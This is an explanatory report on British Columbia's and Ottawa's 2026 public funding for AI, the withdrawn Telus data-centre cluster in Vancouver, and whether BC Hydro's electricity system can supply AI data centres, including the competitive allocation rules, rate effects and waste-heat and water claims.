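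That is a stronger case for public help than a general shortage of data centres would be. Meta and Microsoft are already expanding in Canada, and Anthropic has signed a lease for a $10 billion site in Nova Scotia. Ben Lobb, the federal Conservatives' AI critic, said in May that data centres "don't need government involvement or tax dollars". He may be right about building them, but the government's better argument is about who gets to use them.

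An earlier deal shows how the goal can become unclear. In December 2024 Ottawa awarded $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to help pay for computing at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, developed by CoreWeave, a New Jersey company. The money supported a Canadian AI developer, but much of it was to pass through Cohere to the American company.

### Shares, grants and contracts

B.C. invests mainly through InBC, a provincially owned company that buys stakes in growing businesses and puts money into venture funds. By the end of March 2026, it had committed $187 million to 16 companies and 10 funds, according to InBC's *2025/26 Annual Service Plan Report* (2026). The funds had invested in another 24 B.C. companies. AI is only one of many fields these businesses work in.

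In spring 2026 InBC also joined two universities in setting up funds for companies that grow out of academic research:

| | Simon Fraser University (SFU) | University of British Columbia (UBC) |
|---|---|---|
| From InBC | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| From the university | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| To come from others | up to $5 million | up to $20 million |
| Maximum size | $20 million | $40 million |

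The Government of B.C. said the SFU fund's main interests are life sciences, clean technology and "deep tech", meaning products based on difficult science or engineering. It gave the UBC fund a similar focus, without clean technology. Neither fund is specifically for AI, though an AI company could qualify under deep tech.

The $60 million in the headlines included $25 million that still had to be raised from other sources. *InBC and SFU launch an up-to-$20M venture fund* (Sagan, 2026) reported on the day of Eby's remarks that SFU and InBC hoped to raise the remaining $5 million for their fund from investments and gifts. UBC had further to go, and in July Innovation UBC was still advertising for a general partner to choose the investments.

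Ottawa is planning the same kind of investment on a larger scale. A new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund will finance promising AI companies and may take shares in some of them. Before the official announcement, The Logic (2026) reported that the government might also use its $25 billion sovereign wealth fund, a pool of public money for investment, to back "emerging national champions".

Traditional grants still exist. Innovate BC's Ignite programme has offered up to $300,000 to teams of companies and researchers that contribute matching money. Ottawa promised another $500 million for its regional AI programme, which funds AI development and adoption.

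Governments can also help a company by buying from it. Eby wanted B.C. to do more of this, and Ottawa has said it will become an "anchor customer", meaning a large and reliable early buyer, for Canadian AI firms. In April, Ottawa announced a purchasing programme for smaller businesses (BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*). Unlike a subsidy, a contract gives the public a product. A first sale to a government department also helps a young company persuade other customers. However, officials may buy a poor product because it is local. Neither government has set a figure for how much Canadian AI it intends to buy.

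Eby's government called its part of this effort Look West. The targets included raising the value of the province's technology sector by 75% and doubling its workforce to 400,000, according to BetaKit's *UBC and InBC launch new fund to support university spinouts* (2026). InBC's 40 companies employ just over 1,900 people, compared with the goal of 200,000 extra jobs.

### The Telus project

On 11 May, Telus and Solomon announced a plan to expand an existing facility in Kamloops, convert an office building in Vancouver's Mount Pleasant neighbourhood, and build a ten-storey data centre downtown beside BC Place stadium. Westbank, a local property developer, was Telus's partner at the two Vancouver sites. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C* (Hemmadi, 2026) puts the downtown building, the largest of the three, at up to 100 MW, compared with 26 MW for Mount Pleasant and up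 to 25 MW for Kamloops.

Nobody published a cost, and the $9 billion figure in the announcement measured something else. In the company's news release, TELUS (2026), chief executive Darren Entwistle spoke of "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy". TELUS later describes roughly the same sum as economic value that the finished cluster would deliver to British Columbia. Company spending is different from value received by a province, and the release includes no calculation for either.

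#### What Ottawa had agreed to

The federal role was smaller than the ceremony suggested. "No funding has yet been committed or distributed," the Government of Canada (2026) wrote in its release. Telus had signed a memorandum of understanding, but the two sides had not settled its terms by November, Galea and Castaldo (2026) reported in the Globe and Mail article *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*. Telus and its partners would have had to pay for the project unless Ottawa later agreed to contribute.

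"We shouldn't sugar-coat it," Solomon said at the announcement, quoted in meadowlakeNOW's *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026). "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars." He argued that Canada had to accept some risk to stay competitive. But without a price or any federal terms, the public could not tell how much of that risk it would bear.

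The Telus plan was better than most on ownership. Telus buys its own chips and sells computing as a service, whereas its rival Bell rents out its AI data centres to companies such as CoreWeave. Entwistle could therefore say that Canadians would own and control the infrastructure, which meets both parts of the definition of sovereign AI capacity. But Telus intended to use more than 60,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company. The U.S. government already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, so it would have had some power over whether Telus could replace its chips or add more.

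#### The opposition and the withdrawal

Opponents organised quickly. *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver* (Fishman, 2026), published in the student newspaper The Martlet, profiled Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old at the centre of the campaign. Hundreds of people protested in Vancouver over the summer because of the project's likely effects on the environment, neighbourhoods and housing. KamloopsBCNow's *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather* reported protests against AI data centres in a dozen cities.

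Vancouver's council put off the Mount Pleasant rezoning until after the October municipal election. In November the new council was due to consider a motion that could require independent environmental assessments and perhaps new fees from data centre owners.

Telus was the first to leave. Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* first reported the departure on 14 November, and both companies confirmed it. Telus did not say why, but a source told the Globe that the lack of local support had made the company reconsider, and that it was still open to opportunities at the two sites.

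Money probably mattered as well. Entwistle retired at the end of June, and his successor, Victor Dodig, has cut the dividend and been selling assets. BetaKit's *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) mentions mounting debt and a share price down nearly 25% since January. Analysts had warned that Entwistle's plan to buy chips was expensive and that the chips could become outdated. Dodig has talked instead about connecting other developers' data centres to Telus's fibre network, and about *shells*, buildings with secured power but no computers. This change of strategy explains why Telus would want fewer projects of this kind, and the protests help explain why it dropped Vancouver and kept Kamloops.

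Telus now plans to reach 20 MW in Kamloops by the end of 2028. That is less than a seventh of the 150 MW it had promised for the whole cluster by 2032, although it says it is looking for other B.C. locations. Westbank insists that both Vancouver projects will continue. It told BetaKit that it had chosen new Canadian partners who "will meet sovereignty requirements", but it has not named them. The partners' finances will matter because a court has appointed a receiver for another of Westbank's downtown sites, according to Daily Hive.

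### "AI for All" and the public's doubts

The federal government published its national AI strategy, "AI for All", in early June 2026. The full document, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, covers the additional compute money and the Tech Growth Fund described above. It also includes $200 million for AI projects in health care and $500 million to help smaller businesses adopt AI, financed through the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal bank for entrepreneurs.

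Its central idea is that Canada invents AI but does not use enough of it. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Ottawa wants 60% to adopt it by 2034. It expects AI to add 3% to the country's economic output, or nearly $200 billion, and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

Those hopes depend on a public that is divided about AI. In the surveys the strategy cites, 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy. From this, ISED concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on wider use, and it proposes free AI training for everyone.

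Technology critic Paris Marx objected to this way of thinking in *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians*, a column for The Tyee. He argued that the public is right to be concerned and that the prime minister and his colleagues "have framed our reluctance as ignorance" (Marx, 2026).

The government responds in the strategy itself, where Solomon's introduction acknowledges "real concerns" about jobs, privacy, sustainability and trust. The first of the strategy's six parts covers protection, including privacy and online safety laws. ISED writes there that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, and that trust is "not a brake on innovation". It also says that businesses are not being stubborn. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% say they see no benefit for what they sell, which ISED calls a "translation problem".

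Marx's criticism is unfair to the strategy as a whole but right about the diagnosis. ISED puts low literacy beside low trust as though the first largely explained the second, but two poor rankings in the same survey cannot establish that. People may distrust AI because they know something about it. British Columbians had just learned that OpenAI banned a future mass shooter without calling the police, and a free course would not make that less alarming. The 78% might also be right that AI has little to offer their businesses yet.

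Most of the reported complaints in the Vancouver protests concerned land, housing and the environment. Lessons in AI cannot answer those complaints, because someone can understand how a language model works and still not want a data centre next door. Ottawa seems to have recognised this by September, when it issued principles that do address such objections. According to Kervin (2026), in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*, they ask data centres to protect electricity customers, limit water use and show local benefits.

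### Grant, loan, share or subsidy?

Ravi Kahlon, then B.C.'s jobs minister, argued for public investment in data centres and AI firms at Web Summit on the day Eby spoke. He said there had been a time "when all we did was write grants to companies", which was sometimes necessary, but that these investments would bring a return. He said the government would not make them "unless we thought there was a real benefit for the public".

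That day, Solomon told reporters that public support exists to help entrepreneurs and keep them in Canada, and that they are "solving problems like medical breakthroughs". He said he did not want to invest public money in "people in other countries and billionaires", CKOM reported.

The two ministers were describing different returns, and a government can get one without the other. Kahlon's could be money, while Solomon's is the presence of a company and its staff.

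In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government has $3 million to support a B.C. start-up. It could give the firm a grant, or lend it the money for five years at 5% simple interest, so that the firm owes $3.75 million at the end. It could buy 10% of the firm at a valuation of $30 million. Or it could pay $3 million of the firm's $4.5 million computing bill. If the firm succeeds, it is worth $150 million after five years. If it fails, its creditors get nothing. The table shows how much cash the government gets back, excluding taxes.

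| | Succeeds in B.C. | Fails | Succeeds, then moves to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $0 | $0 | $0, unless the contract demands repayment |
| Loan | $3.75 million | $0 | $3.75 million |
| 10% share | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Compute subsidy | $0, or up to $3 million if repayable | $0 | $0, or up to $3 million if repayable |

Kahlon's preference for investment makes sense on these numbers. The share breaks even if one such firm in five succeeds, whereas the loan breaks even only if four in five repay. Most start-ups are risky, so a government that lends to them at ordinary interest rates will usually lose money, while one that buys shares can recover its losses on many failures from a single success. Shares are less profitable in practice because later investors dilute the government's portion, the government may wait ten years to sell, and ministers may be tempted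 to rescue a failing "champion" that it partly owns.

The last column is a problem for Solomon because a shareholder does just as well when the company moves to the United States, while B.C. loses the jobs, the income tax and the expertise. To keep firms in Canada, the government has to write that into the agreement, for example by requiring a company that leaves within five years to return the money. The compute fund requires recipients to do the funded work in Canada. The programme guide doesn't require them to stay for any set period afterwards, but individual agreements could.

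The table doesn't show that a compute subsidy can benefit Canada even if the start-up fails. If the data centre is in Canada, some of the money supports a business there. How much stays in the country depends on who owns the data centre, and a large part of any computing bill ultimately pays for imported chips.

The four rows also leave out what would have happened without the money. If the start-up would have stayed and bought the same computing anyway, the public gets nothing for a grant or a non-repayable subsidy. With a share, the public might still profit, but it could have done so as an ordinary investor.

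### Bidding against Alabama

Research suggests that subsidies often don't decide where companies go, contrary to the assumption behind Eby's story of a company with a $100 million offer from Alabama. Timothy Bartik, an American economist, reviewed the evidence in 2018 and estimated that typical state and local incentives change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. A company also has good reason to mention a rival offer to a premier, whether or not it means to accept.

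Data centres may be an exception. They need power, land and a network connection but few local workers or customers, so they can go almost anywhere. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by data centre companies that used the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. B.C. might therefore have to subsidize data centres to attract them, whereas subsidies for AI researchers would often go to people who had already decided to stay.

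A subsidy that works for one government can still be a waste for all of them together. For years Kansas and Missouri paid companies to move back and forth across the state line that runs through Kansas City, which gained the region very little. In 2019 the two states agreed to stop. Canadian provinces could make a similar agreement, but it would not bind U.S. states such as Alabama.

Ottawa states in its strategy that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country, and that those moving to the United States go for customers and capital. If that is the main reason companies leave, growth funding and government contracts are better answers than matching a foreign bid, because they provide capital and customers in Canada.

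### Jobs and stranded assets

Anne Pasek, who holds a research chair in media, culture and the environment at Trent University in Ontario, was more doubtful than the ministers. She thought the Telus design was less harmful than most, but told The Canadian Press that data centre companies often "just pack up and leave". That could create stranded assets, which are costly facilities that lose their use or their owner before they have paid for themselves. She said it remained to be seen whether AI infrastructure would produce "enduring local value", which Solomon seemed to take for granted. She also asked what would happen "when the bubble pops", meaning when AI investment collapses.

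The local value cannot come mainly from jobs. Telus forecast more than 1,000 construction jobs and "hundreds" of permanent ones. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and its auditors reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time. At that rate, the two Vancouver sites, planned at about 500,000 square feet in total, would employ around 100. Telus might have needed more because it planned to run a computing service as well as a building, and Kamloops would have added some jobs. Still, an office tower of the same size would employ far more people.

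A better argument is that B.C. companies would get to use the computers. Ken Sim, then Vancouver's mayor, said in the Telus release that the city's businesses would be "first in line", but neither Telus nor the government announced any term giving them priority. Most AI work can also run on computers in another province without a noticeable delay, so a Vancouver start-up gains little from having the chips nearby. Affordable access would help it more, and a data centre in Quebec could provide that.

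The evidence in late 2026 pointed to a shortage of computing capacity rather than a bubble. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab told BetaKit in November. Telus said its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. But Rimouski started with 500 chips, so selling out is weak evidence that customers would want 60,000 more. A shortage today also doesn't guarantee that data centres will be full in 2032. Mullin noted that the big Canadian projects all assume an enormous increase in demand.

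In a crash, the chips would lose value fastest, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. The building and its power connection could last for decades, and another company might use them. Whether the public suffers depends on what the government has promised. A government that has bought a year of computing can stop buying, but one that has guaranteed a developer's debt for twenty years remains bound by that guarantee. Pasek's warning therefore matters most for the guarantees in the November budget, whose terms Ottawa has not yet published.

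Telus's departure was a mild version of what she described. The company left before the Vancouver data centres were built, and no federal payment to the project is publicly known, so the public appears to have lost little except time. If Ottawa had already guaranteed the loans, it too would have been looking for a new tenant. Ottawa could reduce that risk on later projects by paying only for the computing a data centre delivers, and by keeping a claim on the building if the operator leaves.

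### Is anybody measuring the return?

Some of the promises are easy to check. Statistics Canada already asks businesses whether they use AI, so its surveys will show whether adoption reaches 60%. The 2025 budget gave the agency $25 million over six years to measure how organisations use AI and what effects it has. Technology jobs in B.C. can also be counted against Eby's target, if the new provincial government keeps it.

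The federal job numbers are less clear. The strategy gives the number of new jobs by 2031 as "up to" 250,000 in one place and "over" 250,000 in another, so the figure could be a maximum or a minimum. A separate promise of up to 90,000 "AI-related jobs and work placement opportunities" includes 45,000 places in existing student and summer job programmes and 35,000 through schemes such as Skills for Success. Officials can count these jobs and placements, but many will last only a few months. Nobody will be able to measure the $200 billion gain in output directly, because nobody will know how the economy would have grown without the strategy.

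B.C. has mostly counted activity rather than results. InBC reports how many people its companies employ. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show how many jobs InBC's money created, because many of those people would have had the same jobs anyway. Trade and Invest BC, the province's investment agency, was even vaguer about the conference where Eby spoke. Its *Web Summit Vancouver 2026 Delivers Global Connections and Investment Outcomes* describes receptions, breakfasts and introductions at length but gives no figure for investment or jobs.

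The compute fund could produce the best evidence of all. Every recipient must report to ISED each year on how it used the money and what technical progress it made, although the programme guide does not provide for publishing the results. More usefully, because the fund had more applicants than money, ISED could compare firms that narrowly won funding with firms that narrowly missed out, looking at their sales, Canadian staff and headquarters location after five years. The two groups would have been similar at the start, so a lasting difference between them would be a fair estimate of the subsidy's effect. ISED has not announced such a study.

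## Can B.C.'s electricity system supply the AI industry?

British Columbia can supply a few large AI data centres, but probably not everyone who wants to build one. The first round of the province's competitive process offers up to 400 MW. Data centres using all of that power continuously would consume about 3,500 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much new supply as BC Hydro agreed in May 2026 to buy for delivery by 2033. Mines, gas export plants, homes and electric cars will also need more power over the same period.

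### Why low rates bring a queue

Electricity is one of the largest running costs of a data centre, so a low rate matters more to its owner than to most businesses. Generating B.C.'s power also emits little carbon, which helps technology companies that have promised to cut their emissions. Dams can store water until customers need electricity, so hydro suits a data centre, which runs day and night, better than wind or solar power alone.

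The rates are low largely because most of the big dams are decades old. BC Hydro charges customers according to the average cost of its system, in which cheap old dams offset expensive new projects. A new data centre pays close to that average, but supplying it may require a new wind farm or dam whose power costs more. BC Hydro's rates are regulated, so it cannot raise them to deter buyers, and would-be customers join a queue.

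When B.C. paused new connections for cryptocurrency miners in December 2022, 21 projects were waiting for about 1,400 MW, more than the province's newest large dam can produce. Barchart reported that the ban on new mining connections is now permanent. Adrian Dix, Eby's energy minister, said the process for data centres was a response to rising electricity rates in some U.S. states, which some experts attribute to data centres.

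Friesen (2026) reported in *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* that Ontario had joined Alberta, Quebec and B.C. in setting its own rules on grid access, power costs and local approvals.

### Megawatts, gigawatt-hours and Site C

Capacity, measured in megawatts (MW), is the most a power station can produce at one moment, while energy is what it produces over time. A station running at 1,000 MW for one hour produces one gigawatt-hour (GWh).

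A hydroelectric utility can run short of generating capacity or water. On a freezing January evening, it may have plenty of water behind its dams but too few turbines to meet everyone's demand at once. A drought can leave it without enough water to run the turbines it has.

In May 2026, the obvious comparison for Telus's planned 150 MW was Site C, a dam on the Peace River in northeastern B.C. It cost about $16 billion and reached full operation in August 2025. The usual figure for its capacity is 1,100 MW, though some later statements put the installed turbines at about 1,230 MW. BC Hydro expected it to produce about 5,100 GWh in an average year, but the dam has not been fully operational long enough to test that forecast.

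| Load | Share of Site C's maximum output | Energy in a year without pause | Share of Site C's expected annual energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW: Telus's current plan for Kamloops | about 2% | 175 GWh | 3% |
| 150 MW: the Telus cluster as announced | 12–14% | 1,314 GWh | 26% |
| 300 MW: the AI share of the first round | 24–27% | 2,628 GWh | 52% |
| 400 MW: the whole first round | 33–36% | 3,504 GWh | 69% |

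The comparison made in May is accurate, but the share of capacity alone understates the load. The river at Site C doesn't carry enough water to run every turbine at full power all year, so the dam averages about half its maximum output. A data centre runs much closer to its maximum, and therefore takes about twice as large a share of the dam's energy as of its capacity.

Data centres rarely run at their full connection capacity all the time. At an average of 80% of capacity, the Telus cluster would use about 1,050 GWh a year, or a fifth of Site C's energy, and the full 400 MW would use a little over half.

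### How the competitive process works

According to the Government of B.C.'s *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, Bill 31 (the Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025) and a regulation under it require BC Hydro to hold a competition for AI, data centre and hydrogen-export projects of 10 MW or more. The 2026 round covers only AI and other data centres. Mining, forestry, manufacturing, liquefied natural gas (LNG) and hydrogen for use within B.C. do not have to compete.

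BC Hydro (2026) set out the rules in its request for applications, issued on 1 February:

1. By 9 March, each applicant had to describe a project of 10 to 145 MW and provide a bank guarantee of $25,000 per megawatt. For a 100 MW project that is $2.5 million.
2. BC Hydro checked that applicants met three conditions. They had to have sound finances, agree to pay at least 10% more than the ordinary rate, and agree to cut their electricity use by at least 10% on a day's notice without compensation.
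3. Applicants that passed had until 4 May to pay for a study of what connecting the project would involve. The fee was $75,000 for a connection to the high-voltage network and either $10,000 or $75,000 for one to the local network.
4. BC Hydro planned to deliver the studies by 11 August. Applicants then had two weeks to make their final offers, in which they could raise the price or promise deeper cuts.
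5. BC Hydro would score the offers, rank AI projects separately from other data centres, and announce the outcome to applicants in mid-September.

The scoring gives the ownership of a project as much weight as its cost:

| What BC Hydro scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Costs and benefits to BC Hydro, including price and promised cuts in use | 30% |
| Data sovereignty, including foreign control and access | 30% |
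| Economic benefits to the community and province | 20% |
| Environmental effects, including heat recovery and efficient use of power and water | 10% |
| Benefits to and effects on First Nations | 10% |

A foreign company may apply, but it might not get points that a Canadian one would. The contest is stricter in this respect than the federal compute fund, which does not require suppliers to be under Canadian control. The environmental criteria are weaker. They include whether a building is ready for heat recovery, so a project could earn credit without a customer for its heat.

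Two projects at the 145 MW maximum would take 290 of the 300 MW allocated to AI. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) states that each request is all or nothing, so the utility would not reduce a 50 MW project to fit a 40 MW gap.

A successful project gets the right to enter or stay in the ordinary connection queue, where BC Hydro studies it in more detail, but it is not guaranteed any power. The 400 MW is a maximum, and BC Hydro may lower it if it decides the system cannot handle that much.

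The current allocation covers two years from February 2026. BC Hydro expected to offer a further one-year allocation in early 2028, and the regulation sets no amounts after that. The province has not promised 400 MW every two years, although short descriptions of the policy suggest it has.

#### Who applied and who won

No list of applicants or winners has turned up. BC Hydro's rules allow but do not require it to publish their names and project locations. It has said it may publish combined results but will keep individual bids private.

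The September announcement was due about five weeks before the provincial election. Without a published result, it is unclear whether BC Hydro awarded all 400 MW, awarded less, or missed its target date.

Lorne Doerkson's cabinet took office on 20 November, and he gave his ministers their instructions four days later, according to the Government of B.C.'s *Premier Doerkson sets priorities for new government in mandate letters* (2026). The energy ministry, called Energy and Climate Solutions under Eby, is now Energy, Mines and Petroleum Resources. The new government does not appear to have announced any change to the competitive process. Bill 31 stays in force unless the legislature repeals it, but a cabinet can usually amend a regulation without a vote, so the new government could raise or lower the 400 MW figure fairly easily.

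### Did Telus have to compete?

At least part of the Telus project almost certainly got its power outside the contest. Telus said in May that it had already secured an initial 85 MW from BC Hydro, according to TelecomTV's *Telus and Government of Canada advance work to scale Canada’s sovereign AI*, but BC Hydro did not plan to choose the contest's winners until September.

The most likely explanation is an exemption for projects already well advanced. The Government of B.C. (2026) said a project could continue under the old process if it had signed an agreement for a detailed connection study or, on the local network, paid a design deposit. Some of the 85 MW may also have been existing supply at Telus's Kamloops data centre. BC Hydro declined to discuss individual customers when a participant at an information session asked how it would treat the Telus and Bell projects.

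The source of the other 65 MW is unknown. At full size, the Kamloops and Mount Pleasant sites would together need about 51 MW. If the 85 MW covered both, about 34 MW was left for the downtown Vancouver site, which was to use up to 100 MW. The rest of the downtown site's supply might have had to come from the contest, unless the earlier agreement covered later expansion.

Telus has left the two Vancouver sites, and neither it nor Westbank has said who now holds the power reserved for them. Westbank plans to build both with new partners. If it does, BC Hydro could still have to meet most of the original demand.

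The exemption means 400 MW is not a limit on the whole industry. The same participant said that Telus and Bell had announced B.C. projects totalling "well over 400 MW". Any of those projects that qualified for the exemption would add to the load BC Hydro awarded in the contest, as would data centres under 10 MW. The total is hard to estimate because BC Hydro refused to say how many megawatts of data centre projects were in its queue when the contest opened.

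### Is there enough power?

BC Hydro projected that electricity demand in the province would rise by at least 15% by 2030, according to RED FM's *B.C. launches competitive power process for AI and data centres* (2026). Its system supplies roughly 55,000 to 60,000 GWh a year, so a 15% rise would be 8,000 to 9,000 GWh. Data centres using the full 400 MW would account for about two-fifths of that increase.

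They are unlikely to use that much by 2030. The contest rules let a winner keep its guarantee if it starts taking power by the end of 2034, and large data centres usually increase their power use in stages. It is also unclear how much AI demand BC Hydro had already included in its projection.

#### New supply

BC Hydro has been buying power from private wind, solar and other renewable projects. Its 2024 call for power produced ten contracts, which the Government of B.C. said could supply 500,000 homes. At the government's usual estimate of about 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home each year, that is about 5,000 GWh a year.

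A second call, in 2025, sought up to 5,000 GWh more and drew offers of more than 9,100 GWh. BC Hydro accepted about 3,500 GWh, according to *British Columbia accelerates clean electricity growth with latest BC Hydro call* (2026), a statement from CanREA, the renewable energy industry's association. BC Hydro announced the result on 13 May, the day after Eby warned that demand could be overwhelming. The new projects are due by October 2033.

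Developers offered BC Hydro far more power than it bought. Some of the rejected projects may have been too expensive or badly placed, but the number of offers suggests that the province's main constraints are cost and time. A developer can often build a data centre in two or three years, while new generation and the lines to carry it usually take much longer.

The dams can provide more capacity sooner than they can provide more energy. *B.C. Energy Minister Dix announces upgrades to multiple hydro dams* (Depner, 2026) describes upgrades, announced in June 2026, that are intended to raise the power supply by 7%. They include a sixth generating unit at the Revelstoke Dam that would add 500 MW by 2032. The extra unit will help on cold evenings by letting more water through at once, but it will add little energy over a year because the Columbia River will carry no more water than before. Although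 500 MW is more than the whole contest offers, the unit could not by itself keep 400 MW of data centres running all year.

New dams would add both. The same month, the province was considering a dam of up to 750 MW on the Peace River, known as Site E, and a 900 MW project near Bute Inlet on the coast (Depner, 2026, *B.C. eyes two new hydropower dams, including Site E near Alberta border*). Site C cost nearly twice its original budget and took ten years to build, so neither project is likely to help the first round's winners.

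BC Hydro is also keeping gas in its electricity supply. In August, Swagath (2026) reported in *BC Hydro to buy Island Generation facility in British Columbia* that the utility would buy a 275 MW natural gas plant in Campbell River. The plant already supplies Vancouver Island, so the purchase secures existing capacity without adding any.

#### Dry years

B.C. can import electricity to cover a shortfall, but it has to pay for it. In one financial year during the drought of 2023 and 2024, BC Hydro imported over 10,000 GWh more electricity than it exported, about a fifth of what its customers used. A full 400 MW of data centres would have increased those net imports by up to a third.

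The power cuts that contest applicants must accept would barely help in such a year. BC Hydro's minimum is 10% of a project's load for 144 hours a year. Across 400 MW, that saves less than 6 GWh of the roughly 3,500 GWh the data centres would use. The cuts would help more on the coldest evenings, when they could free up 40 MW, but even that is modest next to B.C.'s record demand of about 11,300 MW, set in January 2024. Applicants could earn extra points by offering more, but BC Hydro has not published their offers.

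Site C offers limited protection against drought because it reuses water that has already passed through two dams upstream. If the big reservoir behind the first dam is low, Site C also generates less electricity.

#### Competing demand

Many of the new customers that could compete with data centres for power do not have to enter the contest. An LNG plant that runs on electricity can use 200 MW or more, so tripling LNG production, as Doerkson has promised, could add more demand than the entire first round for data centres. LNG companies can burn some of their own gas instead, which would use less grid power but increase emissions.

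An electric car driven 20,000 kilometres a year uses about 3,600 kilowatt-hours, so the energy for 400 MW of data centres could run more than 950,000 such cars. Most drivers can charge overnight, when demand is low, while a data centre adds to demand at every hour.

The location of new supply also matters. Eby's government planned a $6 billion transmission line from Prince George to Terrace, in the northwest, mainly to serve mines, ports and LNG plants. It would do little to supply a data centre in downtown Vancouver, which depends on lines and substations in the southwest.

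The planned supply looks sufficient for the first round if the projects from both calls start on time and LNG plants do not take most of the output. A second large round and a tripled LNG industry would together require much more generation than BC Hydro had contracted by May 2026. Rachel Kitchin of the environmental group Stand.earth told Canada's National Observer that AI was perhaps "not the highest priority for BC residents". She thought a cap could be useful if it made companies justify their claim on the power.

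### Who pays, and what happens to household rates?

Under BC Hydro's long-standing rules, a large customer pays for the line from its site to the grid. BC Hydro helps pay to strengthen the wider grid, up to a limit linked to the revenue it expects from the customer. Other customers can therefore share the cost of new substations and lines, especially if a data centre uses less power than it forecast or closes early.

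The contest gives applicants a reason to reduce that burden because BC Hydro counts the estimated cost of grid improvements in their scores. An applicant can compensate for a high estimate by offering a higher price or deeper cuts. But the studies' cost estimates are rough, and BC Hydro warns that later studies may raise them.

Whether the 10% premium protects households depends on the cost of new power. If the ordinary industrial rate averages $70 per megawatt-hour, a winning bidder at the minimum premium pays $77. Power from BC Hydro's 2024 call cost about $74 on average at the point of generation, which leaves $3 for transmission, backup in calm weather and all other costs. The table uses invented totals for the full cost and assumes that BC Hydro collects roughly $6 billion a year from its customers.

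| Full cost of new power per megawatt-hour | Annual result for BC Hydro from 400 MW | As a share of customer revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $74 | $11 million gain | 0.2% |
| $90 | $46 million loss | 0.8% |
| $110 | $116 million loss | 1.9% |

Even the worst case in the table would raise the average bill by only about 2%. By comparison, the province approved increases of 3.75% in both April 2025 and April 2026, before any winner of the contest could have connected to the grid. The first round alone is therefore unlikely to raise household bills sharply. Several rounds at the same premium could do so if each required more expensive power than the last.

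BC Hydro could avoid the loss by charging data centres the full cost of the new supply they need. The contest only brings the price closer to that cost, because price is one part of a category worth 30%, and BC Hydro may accept an offer that is not the highest. A bidder with strong Canadian ownership and a good jobs plan could win while paying little more than the minimum.

### The heat and water claims

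Telus promoted its design as unusually green. According to Vancouver Tech Journal, the sites would run on 98% renewable power, use 90% less water than "traditional data centres" and recycle enough waste heat to warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes in Metro Vancouver. These claims are about the three-site plan of May 2026, and new partners at the two Vancouver sites may change the design.

#### Waste heat

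Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 150 MW of computers and cooling equipment would produce about 150 MW of heat. Split among 150,000 homes, that is one kilowatt each, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. Telus has not published how it calculated the number of homes, but because one kilowatt is such a round number, someone may have simply divided the cluster's total power by a fixed allowance per home.

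The total is misleading because some of the heat would be produced in Kamloops, which is more than 300 kilometres from Vancouver and could not warm homes there. The clearest plan was for the downtown building to feed heat into a steam plant below it run by Creative Energy, a company that heats downtown buildings. At 100 MW, that site would produce at most 876 GWh of heat a year.

A small, well-insulated apartment might need 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year for heating and hot water, and an older detached house 20,000. If Creative Energy could use all the heat from the downtown site year-round, it could supply about 175,000 such apartments or 44,000 such houses. But people need much less heat in summer. If half the heat went to waste, those numbers would fall to about 88,000 and 22,000.

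Another difficulty is that liquid that has cooled computer chips is usually much cooler than steam. The steam plant could use it to preheat water, or raise its temperature with heat pumps, which need electricity. The heat could still replace a useful amount of natural gas. The better measure of success would be how much less gas the plant burns in a year, after counting the electricity for the heat pumps.

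Milind Kandlikar, a public policy professor at the University of British Columbia, saw an advantage in the downtown site because it sits above an existing heating system. But he told the National Observer it was unclear whether the site would deliver the promised savings once operating.

#### Water and cooling

Reports differ on the water claim. Vancouver Tech Journal reports a 90% reduction, while iNFOnews reports "up to 90 per cent", which is the best case. Neither gives a figure in litres or defines a traditional data centre.

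The baseline for the 90% cut could be a data centre cooled by evaporating water. At a common industry estimate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 150 MW cluster running continuously would use about 2.4 billion litres a year. A 90% cut would leave roughly 240 million litres, or about 95 Olympic swimming pools. If the baseline were instead a data centre cooled with outside air and almost no water, there might be no saving.

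The design reuses the same liquid by circulating it past the chips in a closed loop. The building still has to get rid of the heat, and it would consume water if it used evaporation to do so on hot days. Kitchin also raised concerns about persistent chemicals in some closed-loop systems, constant noise, and air pollution from backup generators.

Applicants to the contest answer questions about their power and water efficiency, but Telus appears to have secured its first 85 MW outside that process. BC Hydro also generally keeps the details of applicants' answers confidential. Residents could check the claims if the operators published the litres of water used at each site and the heat delivered to customers every year.

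The renewable share may also become harder to verify. BC Hydro is supposed to supply only clean electricity, but it has made its performance harder to track, according to *BC Hydro scales back clean electricity reporting* (Waters, 2026). A yearly average can also hide the gas-fired power that the province generates or imports when water is short.

Trent University researcher Anne Pasek thought the Telus design would reduce the harm from data centres without making them sustainable. That seems right, particularly for electricity. Telus expected its cooling system to use up to 80% less energy than a conventional one, but it still planned a 150 MW cluster. If the operators use all 150 MW, better cooling will let them run more chips but won't leave more power for B.C.'s other customers.
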